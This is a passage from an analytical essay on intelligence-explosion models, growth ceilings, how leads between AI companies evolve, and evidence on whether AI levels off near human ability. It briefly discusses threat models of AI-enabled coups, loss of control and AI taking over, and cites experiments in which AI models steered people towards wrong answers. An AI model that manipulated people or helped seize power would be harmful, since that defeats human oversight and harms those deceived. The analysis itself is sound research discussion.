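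A minimum generation time makes a great difference. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings take nearly four years, and after that computing speed doubles every month. That is growth of about 4,000-fold a year, which is extremely fast but only exponential. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to follow a similar course, in four phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
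2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. A nears its ceiling, growth slows, and the curve flattens like a logistic.

This sequence assumes that each loop improves A by a constant percentage. If each loop added a fixed amount instead, progress would become linear once generation time reached its minimum.

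The S-curve is part of the theory, so pointing out that growth must level off doesn't refute it. The disagreement is about how high the ceiling is and how fast AI approaches it. The height depends on which of the limits Ord lists comes first. In his phases, the growth rate stops rising at the end of phase 2, and someone watching a chart could easily mistake that for the start of the plateau, even though all of phase 3 is still to come.

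An explosion could also be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. Ord points out that if self-improvement only made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade.

### A reproduction number for AI research

A second model, with different equations, also produces a burst of self-amplification that ends. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemiology, where an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. His reproduction number for AI research is

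R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and other bottlenecks, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise later productivity by 6 percent, half of that survives, and further progress becomes 2 percent harder. Then R is 1.5. Because R is above 1, the effects of the improvement grow from one development cycle to the next; if it were below 1, they would fade.

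R has little to do with how fast AI is improving now. More money, chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R in Burtsev's basic model, and when R first passes 1, the acceleration may be too slight to notice. He therefore concludes that the slope of a benchmark curve can't show whether AI research has become self-amplifying. He also finds a speed limit much like Ord's. However much research a company does, each development cycle can multiply the effect of an improvement by at most R, so faster amplification requires shorter cycles or a higher R.

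In Burtsev's model, AI approaches a frontier, the most that current methods can achieve, and σ rises steeply near it. In his main example, σ has doubled by the time AI is halfway to the frontier. If a and χ had not changed, a loop that began with R at 2 would have fallen to 1 by that point, and improvements would no longer amplify themselves from then on. A scientific breakthrough could move the frontier outwards, so this need not be the final ceiling.

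The model can't determine whether AI passes human level before the burst ends. Burtsev puts artificial general intelligence (broad competence across important tasks) halfway to the frontier and superintelligence four-fifths of the way, but says both positions are only illustrative. Anyone using Ord's equations likewise has to supply the ceiling. Both models show what follows from a high or low ceiling, but evidence about its height has to come from elsewhere.

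### Where the numbers come from

The objector can still fairly reply that a mechanism provides only the form of an equation, and that the numbers in it mostly come from past trends.

Thorstad uses world population as a warning. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. But growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that defenders of an intelligence explosion must show that growth would stay fast over many orders of magnitude, not just that it is fast today.

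The population example is also a problem for arguments based on a cause, because population growth was driven by a self-reinforcing loop. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this loop in 1993, and Ord cites his model as a forerunner of today's models of AI. Although the loop was real, people had fewer children as they grew richer, which the 1960 equation left out. An equation for AI research could leave out something just as important.

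Researchers estimate the exponent β from how much extra effort past improvements required. Thorstad cites a study of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and the doublings continued only because companies spent vastly more on it. Using such a figure to forecast an intelligence explosion is also an extrapolation, though of difficulty rather than capability, because it assumes that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the same rate far beyond the range of the data.

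Small errors in the exponents can produce very different forecasts. Suppose two versions of the power law both start at 1 with k = 1 a year, but one has p = 0.95 and the other p = 1.05. After a year they stand at 2.65 and 2.79, a difference of about 5 percent, which no current measure of AI capability could reliably detect. After 20 years the slower one has grown about a millionfold, and the faster one has reached infinity.

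Ord even concedes that unless we already know the form of f, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, because growth could later strengthen or weaken. He would still count accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion. But attempts to find the ceiling by fitting an S-curve also fail because the measurements cover only a limited range.

Past data also describe human researchers, while the forecast is about AI. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to recent philosophical critics, uses evidence from machine learning to argue that very fast growth is plausible. A commenter on the paper's Effective Altruism Forum post questioned its assumptions that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute and that they can be treated like human researchers. The commenter argued that a company staffed by copies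 of one engineer would share all her blind spots. Davidson's co-author replied that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, as engineers do, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for ever weaker candidates. Both points are reasonable, and historical trends can't settle the disagreement because no past laboratory consisted of copies of one researcher.

These doubts weaken confident forecasts of an explosion and of an early plateau equally, because both require assuming values for λ, β and the ceiling.

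Unlike a fitted curve, an argument from a cause lets researchers measure the parts of the cause directly. Before the first nuclear reactor ran in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team measured how neutrons multiplied in piles of uranium and graphite too small to sustain a reaction, then used the results to calculate how large a working pile had to be. As a modest step in this direction, Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. Burtsev wants estimates of a, χ and σ over successive development cycles, both within and across companies, because shared improvements could make the whole industry self-amplifying even if no single company were. Existing tests measure how well AI does research tasks, but not yet how much a better AI researcher speeds up the development of the next one, which is the most important missing input to these models.

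## The reply that a high ceiling still leaves an explosion

The usual reply to the logistic objection is that AI might not level off until an explosion has taken it far above human ability. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a paper from Forethought, whose work often supports the idea of an explosion, predicts that software, chip technology and chip production will all plateau.

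### Bounded, therefore harmless

The best-known version of the reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Harmless supernova fallacy*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to build, lists bad arguments that a supernova is harmless. One of them, "bounded, therefore harmless", is that a supernova's energy is finite, so a flame-retardant jumpsuit will protect you. The energy is finite, but it is still far more than any suit can stop.

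Yudkowsky applied this to AI in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Yudkowsky granted that no mind can expand faster than light and that exponential growth must end when it runs short of atoms and usable energy, but he denied that such distant limits are a reason not to worry.

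He made a similar point about Chollet's claim that a mind needs experience of its environment before it can do anything well. Some experience is certainly necessary, but that could mean three days or three decades. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, far surpassed the best human players after only three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is weak evidence about how much experience an AI scientist would need, but it does show that needing some experience doesn't have to mean needing a lot.

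A reader of the Arbital page reasonably asked whether anyone really commits the supernova fallacy, or whether it is a new kind of straw man. Chollet argued that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks and opposing forces build up. His argument concerns limits that take effect early, not just the ultimate limits set by physics. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* likewise gives reasons for expecting a low ceiling. The charge of fallacy defeats the claim that there is nothing to fear because all growth ends, but it does not apply to arguments like these.

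Yudkowsky's rule about amounts also applies to his own side. Physics leaves vast room for AI to improve, but this doesn't show that AI research will ever use it.

Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but he thinks it unlikely that human thinking is close to the physical limits. He would find it surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper bound just recently. He concludes that both speed and intelligence could rise far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet has since conjectured the opposite. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where there is soon little left to improve.

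### The premises about height and speed

Put as an argument, the reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability has a ceiling, and the ceiling lies far above the best humans.
2. Once AI does most AI research, capability will climb much of the way from human level to the ceiling within a few years at most.
3. Therefore AI will far surpass people soon after it takes over AI research, and will level off only later.

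The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Alexander illustrates the same logic in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with a chart that has a line marked "High". The objection that growth will level off succeeds only if the curve flattens below that line.

The three standards for "transformative" rely on the premises to different degrees. The capability standard requires a high ceiling and progress that doesn't stop on the way up. It doesn't depend on speed, since AI that took a century to get far beyond the best humans would still meet it. The economic standard also depends on a high ceiling, because the ceiling limits how much AI can add to output. But it further requires that more capable AI would raise output a great deal.

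Speed matters most for a shift in power, because a company gains a large advantage only if it can improve a lot before its rivals catch up. It could gain that advantage even if the ceiling were too low to meet the capability standard, for instance by running a thousand times as many AI workers as anyone else, none of them smarter than a very able person.

Davidson and colleagues also point out that a higher ceiling permits a higher top speed if progress accelerates, because the acceleration can last longer. They find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. At that pace, a millionfold increase would take about 20 days. They base this possibility partly on small software improvements that a company could make and test within a day.

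Few of the reply's defenders need anything so extreme. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the first systems able to automate AI development fully could create dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed stock of chips. Yudkowsky suggests that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only 50-fold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. His number is a guess, but it shows that the premise about speed can hold even with large bottlenecks.

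### Two rivals on the same curve

A ceiling does change one important thing, which is how long anyone can stay ahead. Suppose two companies follow the same logistic curve, one of them a fixed time behind the other. While both are far below the ceiling, the leader's advantage is

leader / rival = e^(k × lag)

where k is the growth rate. K, the ceiling, does not appear in this formula. As the leader approaches the ceiling, its advantage shrinks. If the early ratio is q, and the leader has reached a share x of the ceiling, then

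leader / rival = q − (q − 1)x

The ratio therefore falls in a straight line from q, when x is close to 0, to 1, when the leader is at the ceiling.

The absolute gap behaves differently. It starts small, grows, and then closes. It is widest when the leader is half the lag past the curve's midpoint and the rival is half the lag short of it:

largest gap = K tanh(k × lag / 4)

The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the gap can never exceed K.

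This example uses a lag of three months, which is about how long Davidson and colleagues say it takes to train a new leading model. They estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with roughly threefold from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. The table compares that pace with two faster ones. In the middle row, only software speeds up and the stock of chips is fixed.

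| Pace of growth | Leader's early advantage | Largest gap, as a share of the ceiling | Time for which the gap exceeds 10% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace (tenfold a year) | 1.8 times | 14% | 13 months |
| Software alone, at ten times its recent pace | 16 times | 60% | 8 months |
| Software and chips, at ten times the recent pace | 316 times | 89% | 5 months |

(Ten times the pace means ten tenfold gains a year, which is far more than hundredfold growth.)

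At the recent pace, a company three months behind is barely behind. At the fastest pace in the table, a three-month gap corresponds to a factor of 316, and the leader is still about four times ahead when it reaches 99 percent of the ceiling. But the rival also reaches 99 percent within five and a half months of the leader passing the midpoint.

The rival follows the same growth curve as the leader, three months behind. Faster growth makes the lead larger but shorter, and the lead added up over time is always K × 3 months, where K is the ceiling. At the recent pace of growth, the lead is small and lasts for years. If growth is very fast, the lead lasts only a few months, but during that time the leader is near the ceiling while the rival is still near zero.

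A higher ceiling lets the leader keep the early ratio for longer, but doesn't raise it. With a ceiling a million times the starting level, the leader takes about six years to reach the midpoint at the recent pace and about seven months at the fastest pace in the table. Each tenfold increase in the ceiling adds a year to the first figure and about five weeks to the second.

A 316-fold gain in effective compute is a little less than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That would be a serious commercial advantage, but it isn't obviously enough to dominate the world. Progress also comes one model at a time, so if training a model still took three months, the leader would be only about one model ahead, and that model would have to contain the whole gain.

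In reality, growth would probably speed up once AI takes over the research, and the leader would reach that point first. Suppose growth continues at the recent pace up to that threshold and then becomes ten times as fast. The leader crosses the threshold with a 1.8-fold advantage. When the rival crosses it three months later, the advantage is 316-fold, although the lag is still three months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives this widening gap as a reason to expect a winner-take-all race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger view, the "dominance doctrine", on which even a small lead at the threshold becomes insurmountable.

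That last step doesn't follow from the growth alone. If the rival follows the same curve as the leader, it reaches every level the leader has reached, including the ceiling, only three months later.

The rivals might have different ceilings, however. Ord leaves open whether all explosions would end at the same level, since flaws in the AI that started one could stop it early. If the leader's ceiling were ten times as high as the rival's, the leader would end up with a permanent tenfold advantage. The latecomer could also have the higher ceiling. If both start at 1 and grow at the fastest pace in the table, but the rival starts three months later, the leader might level off at 1,000 and the rival, who chose a better design, at 10,000. The rival would then overtake the leader less than seven months after the leader began.

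Ceilings may also come one after another. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that a software explosion would slow after a gain of about a thousandfold, followed by slower explosions that depend on better chips and more chip factories. A rival could catch up in software during the slowdown, and the next explosion would favour whoever controlled the factories.

### How a temporary lead could become permanent

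If the ceiling makes a lead temporary, whether the explosion meets the power standard depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible before others catch up. A sufficient lead is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It means an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder might still choose not to use it, out of caution or for ethical reasons.

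Daniel Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that someone could gain such an advantage even in a gradual takeoff, in which AI progress resembles a much faster industrial revolution. Many people disagree because they think rivals would be only slightly behind and could form coalitions against the leader. Kokotajlo later restated his argument, saying that a 30-year technological lead was probably not decisive for much of human history but has been since the industrial revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and companies often have leads that long.

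In other words, the growth rate multiplied by the lag is what matters, as in the formula for two rivals. A three-month lead would fall just short even at the fast end of Kokotajlo's range.

A few months later he found a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if each company relies entirely on its own discoveries, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. If most discoveries are public, they help both companies advance, and the lead in time shrinks.

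As an invented example, suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and the field produces 400 a year, so the secrets give the leader a three-month lead. If public research speeds up tenfold, the field produces 4,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 secrets give a lead of only nine days. At the fastest pace in the table, a nine-day lead gives the leader a 1.8-fold advantage, the same as before the speedup. Whether the advantage is 1.8-fold or 316-fold therefore depends on whether the extra progress stays private.

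In an explosion driven by software alone, one company might keep much of the new research secret, because its own AI researchers would be producing the ideas and it would need to protect them for months instead of decades. Kokotajlo still thought a single company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A commenter added that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research does, which would help the leader. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure this would be enough to offset the shrinking lead.

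*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises American AI policy for assuming that a temporary speed advantage will become a lasting one, and notes that efficiency gains let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources. This is a good reason to expect competitors to lag only briefly behind the leader, but a weaker reason to think short lags won't matter, because at a high enough growth rate even a short lag gives the leader a large advantage.

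The stronger doubts are about what the leader could do with its advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage may require a very large lead. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so AI may not let a country manufacture new weapons quickly, and the leader would have to overcome its adversaries' nuclear deterrents. It also cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose study of earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that AI is unlikely to bring rapid military dominance. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could conquer the world by force with a lead of a few months. A company with 316 times its rival's effective compute would still have to wait for ordinary factories to build whatever its AI designed.

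Routes to power that need little new hardware are more worrying. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. It also argues that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. Kokotajlo had in mind a company that gains control of the US government through lobbying and activism, with AI making both far more effective, rather than through war. Davidson and colleagues mention the risk that the leaders of the most advanced project would use AI to carry out a coup.

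MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) why such a seizure of power could outlast the lead that made it possible. People could take complete control of a country or an AI company while AI was still at an intermediate level. They would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI taking over by itself, since a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power.

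The ceiling offers no protection against a coup. The two-rivals calculation assumes that the rival keeps its chips, its staff and its freedom to continue, but a successful coup would take these away. The height of the ceiling also matters little, as long as AI reaches the intermediate level that the coup requires.

The prospect of a temporary lead could be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the shifts in power it brings as a cause of war. It adds that a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, into a hierarchy. A leader that expects to lose its advantage within months has a reason to use it soon, and a rival that expects to be weakest during those months has a reason to act before they begin. Chalmers heard a related argument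 from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American military would not try to prevent AI more intelligent than humans, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

### Danger from speed alone

Even without most of the reply's claims about explosive growth, the situation it describes would still be dangerous. In Ord's example of a tenfold speed-up, the curve keeps its shape and ceiling, but AI reaches every point on it in a tenth of the time.

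Ord mainly worries that AI would speed up the processes that create risks more than those that reduce them. AI safety research, companies' deliberations, and society's ability to understand what is happening and respond might fall behind. A law that took two years to pass would arrive after 20 years' worth of progress.

He also expects larger jumps from one model to the next, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. If a company released a new model every six months, each release would contain five years of progress. At the recent tenfold yearly growth, that is a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute per release, compared with about threefold without the speed-up.

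*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists dangers that would arrive sooner, including biological and cyber attacks, labour market disruption and loss of control over AI systems. Governments and companies would have less time to agree to slow down or to forgo certain capabilities.

One answer is that faster AI would speed up the defences too, since the same systems could do safety research or help draft laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI could help, but note that some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them. For example, AI might disrupt society's collective reasoning before it can help anyone govern that disruption. They suggest postponing some decisions until better help is available, for instance through an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System. Better AI would also not necessarily shorten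 elections, court cases and negotiations, which run at a human pace.

The danger depends on the size and duration of the speed-up. A tenfold speed-up that ended after two months would bring 20 months of progress, which most institutions could probably absorb. A ceiling close to current capability would therefore also limit this danger, by ending the speed-up sooner.

### What the reply leaves unproved

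The supernova comparison is persuasive because we already know roughly how hot a supernova is and how much heat a jumpsuit can withstand. We don't know how capable AI would be at the ceiling, or how much capability our institutions could cope with. The comparison shows that something bounded can still be overwhelming, but we need other evidence to tell whether that is true of AI.

Chalmers's appeal to physics has a similar gap. Even if the laws of nature allow minds far beyond ours, progress may stop earlier, at one of the lower ceilings on Ord's list. Chalmers's point about evolution is a reason to doubt that human brains are the best possible thinkers, but it is consistent with a ceiling only slightly above us.

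The premise about speed is also unproved. If research stalled far below the ceiling, even a high ceiling would make little practical difference for a long time. Chalmers's partial answer is that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

An explosion might also raise skill at AI research much more than other abilities, a problem Chalmers calls a "correlation obstacle". It raises whatever ability feeds back on itself, such as programming, but people care about it because of other abilities, such as solving scientific and social problems, waging war or making peace. Chalmers suspects the two are linked closely enough to make an explosion important, because a system that is very good at designing other systems could build some with the missing skills. But he regards the strength of the link as an open question.

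The answer matters most for the economic and power standards. AI could reach a very high ceiling in programming and still be only about as good as a capable person at running a factory, winning an election or commanding an army.

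## The case that AI levels off near human ability

Machines have no obvious limit at the level of the best human performance, so if AI levels off there, something must cause it. People may already perform about as well as is possible, because the world is too unpredictable to do better or because evolution has used up the available gains. Or today's training methods may keep AI near human ability, because it learns from human data or because it learns well only where a computer can grade the answer.

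### Errors nobody can avoid

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known version of the first idea in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think machines far outperform people only at the few tasks, like chess, where human limits such as speed matter a great deal. In many other areas the outcome is partly random, which leaves an "irreducible error" that no amount of intelligence removes, and they think people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

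The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, makes the idea precise. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is the forecaster's error, and it disappears when q equals p. The first term remains no matter how skilled the forecaster is. For events with a true chance of 30 percent, the lowest possible average score is 0.21. Someone who says 40 percent averages 0.22, so a perfect forecaster could do only 0.01 better.

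But p depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose a clue sorts those events into two equal groups, one with a 10 percent chance and the other with a 50 percent chance. For a forecaster who can read the clue, the floor drops from 0.21 to 0.17. So a system that reads more, or notices patterns that people miss, may be able to remove error that no human can. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes this point when it argues that we can't tell from our limited position how random the world is.

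The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, gives two reasons why AI might be near its limit. Our measurements of the world are limited, and even an infinitely advanced model can extract only so much information from them. The world is also partly chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring the present grow into huge errors about the future. If errors double every day, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Smith doesn't conclude that AI is near its limit, though, because he suspects that many phenomena follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too complex for a textbook but that a machine could learn. Human language may be one example, since linguists found few simple laws for it but AI learned it anyway.

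In medicine, experts were far from the lowest possible error rate. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. The AI's error rate was almost three-quarters lower, so at least that share of the physicians' errors was avoidable. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 percent and 47 percent.

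The hard cases somewhat overstate the AI's advantage. Medical journals mostly publish cases that somebody eventually solved, which selects for cases with little irreducible error, and few generalists see such rare diseases. These problems affect the emergency cases less, and the gap there was still 33 points.

### AI and expert forecasters

Forecasting is the test that Narayanan and Kapoor chose themselves. Metaculus, a forecasting site, pits a team of its Pro Forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score per question in each contest, where zero would be a draw:

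| Contest | Bots' score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In mid-2025 the bots seemed to be falling further behind, but within a year they had almost caught up. The summer gap is far too small to show the Pros were better, but it doesn't show the two sides are equal either. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a 95 percent range from the bots being about 6.5 points behind the Pros to about 6 points ahead. Four of the Pros also beat every bot, so individual humans did better than the team score suggests.

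Other contests have had similar results. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, reports that humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

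The Forecasting Research Institute uses its ForecastBench benchmark to compare AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best models 0.017 Brier points behind, about a year of progress, and projected parity for November 2026. But in July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

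Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that nobody has run a proper contest between AI models and superforecasters. His company, Good Judgment, certifies superforecasters, so he has a stake in the answer, but he is right about the benchmark, where the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the newer models have answered none of the same questions. The Institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Hatch's objection applies less to Metaculus, where both sides answer the same questions, though he doesn't accept that Metaculus Pros are equivalent to superforecasters.

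*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports a result from ForecastBench that favours Narayanan and Kapoor. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question. Of 527 forecasters, human and AI, none reliably did better than that price, and 442 did worse. Perhaps the price already contains nearly everything anyone can know. But a market price is mostly a summary of human opinion, so the result could also mean that AI was not yet good enough to improve on it. The result also makes parity on these questions less impressive, because a forecaster who copied the price would have done very well.

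Daniel Reeves, who helped run a 2010 study of predictions about sport and film revenues, expects little room for forecasting better than experts do. In that study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent. Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for instance by capping salaries to keep teams even. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, experts improve on blind guessing by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

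Alexander uses three analogies to estimate how far AI could improve beyond human ability. On his forecasting scale, GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecasters 30, professional superforecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100.

| If the best possible AI improved on top humans as much as … | Its score | Its forecast for an event that will happen, when the market says 50% |
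|---|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the best human team improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs have improved on grandmasters | 85 | 62% |

The estimates are rough, and Alexander says some rest on "napkin-math". But they show that AI could be far better than any human on a forecasting scale and still change most forecasts only modestly. He says such an AI would also be better at noticing risks nobody had thought to ask about, which these scores don't measure.

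*AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that are already false or soon will be. That is premature for forecasting, because no comparison yet shows AI meaningfully ahead of trained teams. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) claims only that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. He treats conditional questions, about what would happen if some other event occurred, as an open problem.

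Still, a draw in 2026 is weak evidence for a ceiling, because an AI that goes on to surpass humans must first match them. The bots gained 19 points on the Pros between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and only one more by summer. That slowdown is consistent with a plateau, but also with chance.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) offers a reason to expect AI to keep improving. It argues that the limits on human foresight are structural, so a system without them could do better. It also predicts that AI will replace individual people's scattered errors with systematic errors that models share. That would help only up to a point, because averaging cancels scattered errors but not shared ones. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the Pros, much worse than the ten best bots alone.

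### Persuasion

Persuasion also has a limit, because the listener decides, and some people won't give up their savings no matter what anyone says.

Two experiments from 2025 found AI ahead of ordinary people at persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates where AI and humans were not equally persuasive. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to steer quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers. An AI model was better at both, and the quiz-takers it steered towards wrong answers earned less money.

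The quiz comes closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, since the victims lost money. But the victims didn't know they were acting against their interests, the sums were small, and the human persuaders weren't trained negotiators or salespeople. Both experiments also used models that are now well out of date. The results show that AI can be more persuasive than a typical person, but they provide little evidence of how it compares with the best human persuaders, or how far anyone could surpass them.

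### Learning from people

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. A perfect prediction of what a mediocre doctor would write includes the doctor's mistakes, so it may seem that such training can't produce anything better than its human sources.

Human records also leave a lot out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists the lack of data on things people know but can't put into words as one of its ceilings. Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could write down how to make them. Many employees each know a few tricks, some without realising it, and a model trained on text would learn almost none of them.

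Even so, a student can surpass its teachers by combining their answers. If three doctors are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With eleven doctors, this rises to 92 percent. Combining answers fails when the doctors share a misconception, so it can't remove errors that a whole profession makes.

AI can also learn from sources other than people's opinions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that scientists had measured in the lab. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that accuracy had stuck at about 40 percent before AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. The earlier attempts also used computer programs, so the comparison isn't simply between humans and AI, but AlphaFold went well beyond what anyone could have taught it. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that AI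 could get past a shortage of good human data fairly smoothly by learning from its own attempts, in simulation and in the real world. For knowledge like Zeiss's, Smith imagines workers wearing smart glasses and gloves that record what they do.

*From AGI to ASI* also discusses the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's worry that machines might never develop the deep, compact models of the world that people have. People are forced to build these models because they can take in and pass on information only slowly. A machine that reads whole books in seconds is under less pressure to build them. The paper replies that training on human data seems to pass on at least some human abstractions, but leaves open whether that is enough.

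Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI's ability is not capped at the level of human data. The best AI score on the top tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. AI has since moved on to problems with no known answer. Smith describes how an AI model disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and how Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help understand the result.

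In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that a separate proof of a more general version, made without AI, was announced the same day. The Claude proof was a joint effort, and people may have been able to solve the problem on their own, so the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is better evidence that AI can do mathematics that people had failed to do.

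### Where no computer can mark the answer

These successes don't rule out a narrower argument. Much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check a proof or run the code. No program can tell whether a constitution is wise or a research plan is promising. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that performance may plateau on tasks like these.

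The usual substitute is human judgement, which sets a different kind of ceiling. People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, so a model that learns from human ratings can become better than its raters at producing the work. But it can't easily learn improvements that the raters can't recognise.

Automatic scores can also be too noisy for an AI to learn much from them. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent, and one forecaster says 70 percent while another says 60. The better forecaster's average Brier score is only 0.01 lower, while luck moves the difference on any single question by about 0.09. It takes about 340 such questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error, and the Metaculus Cup has about 50. An AI can learn from past questions as well, but important elections happen far less often than a computer can generate algebra problems.

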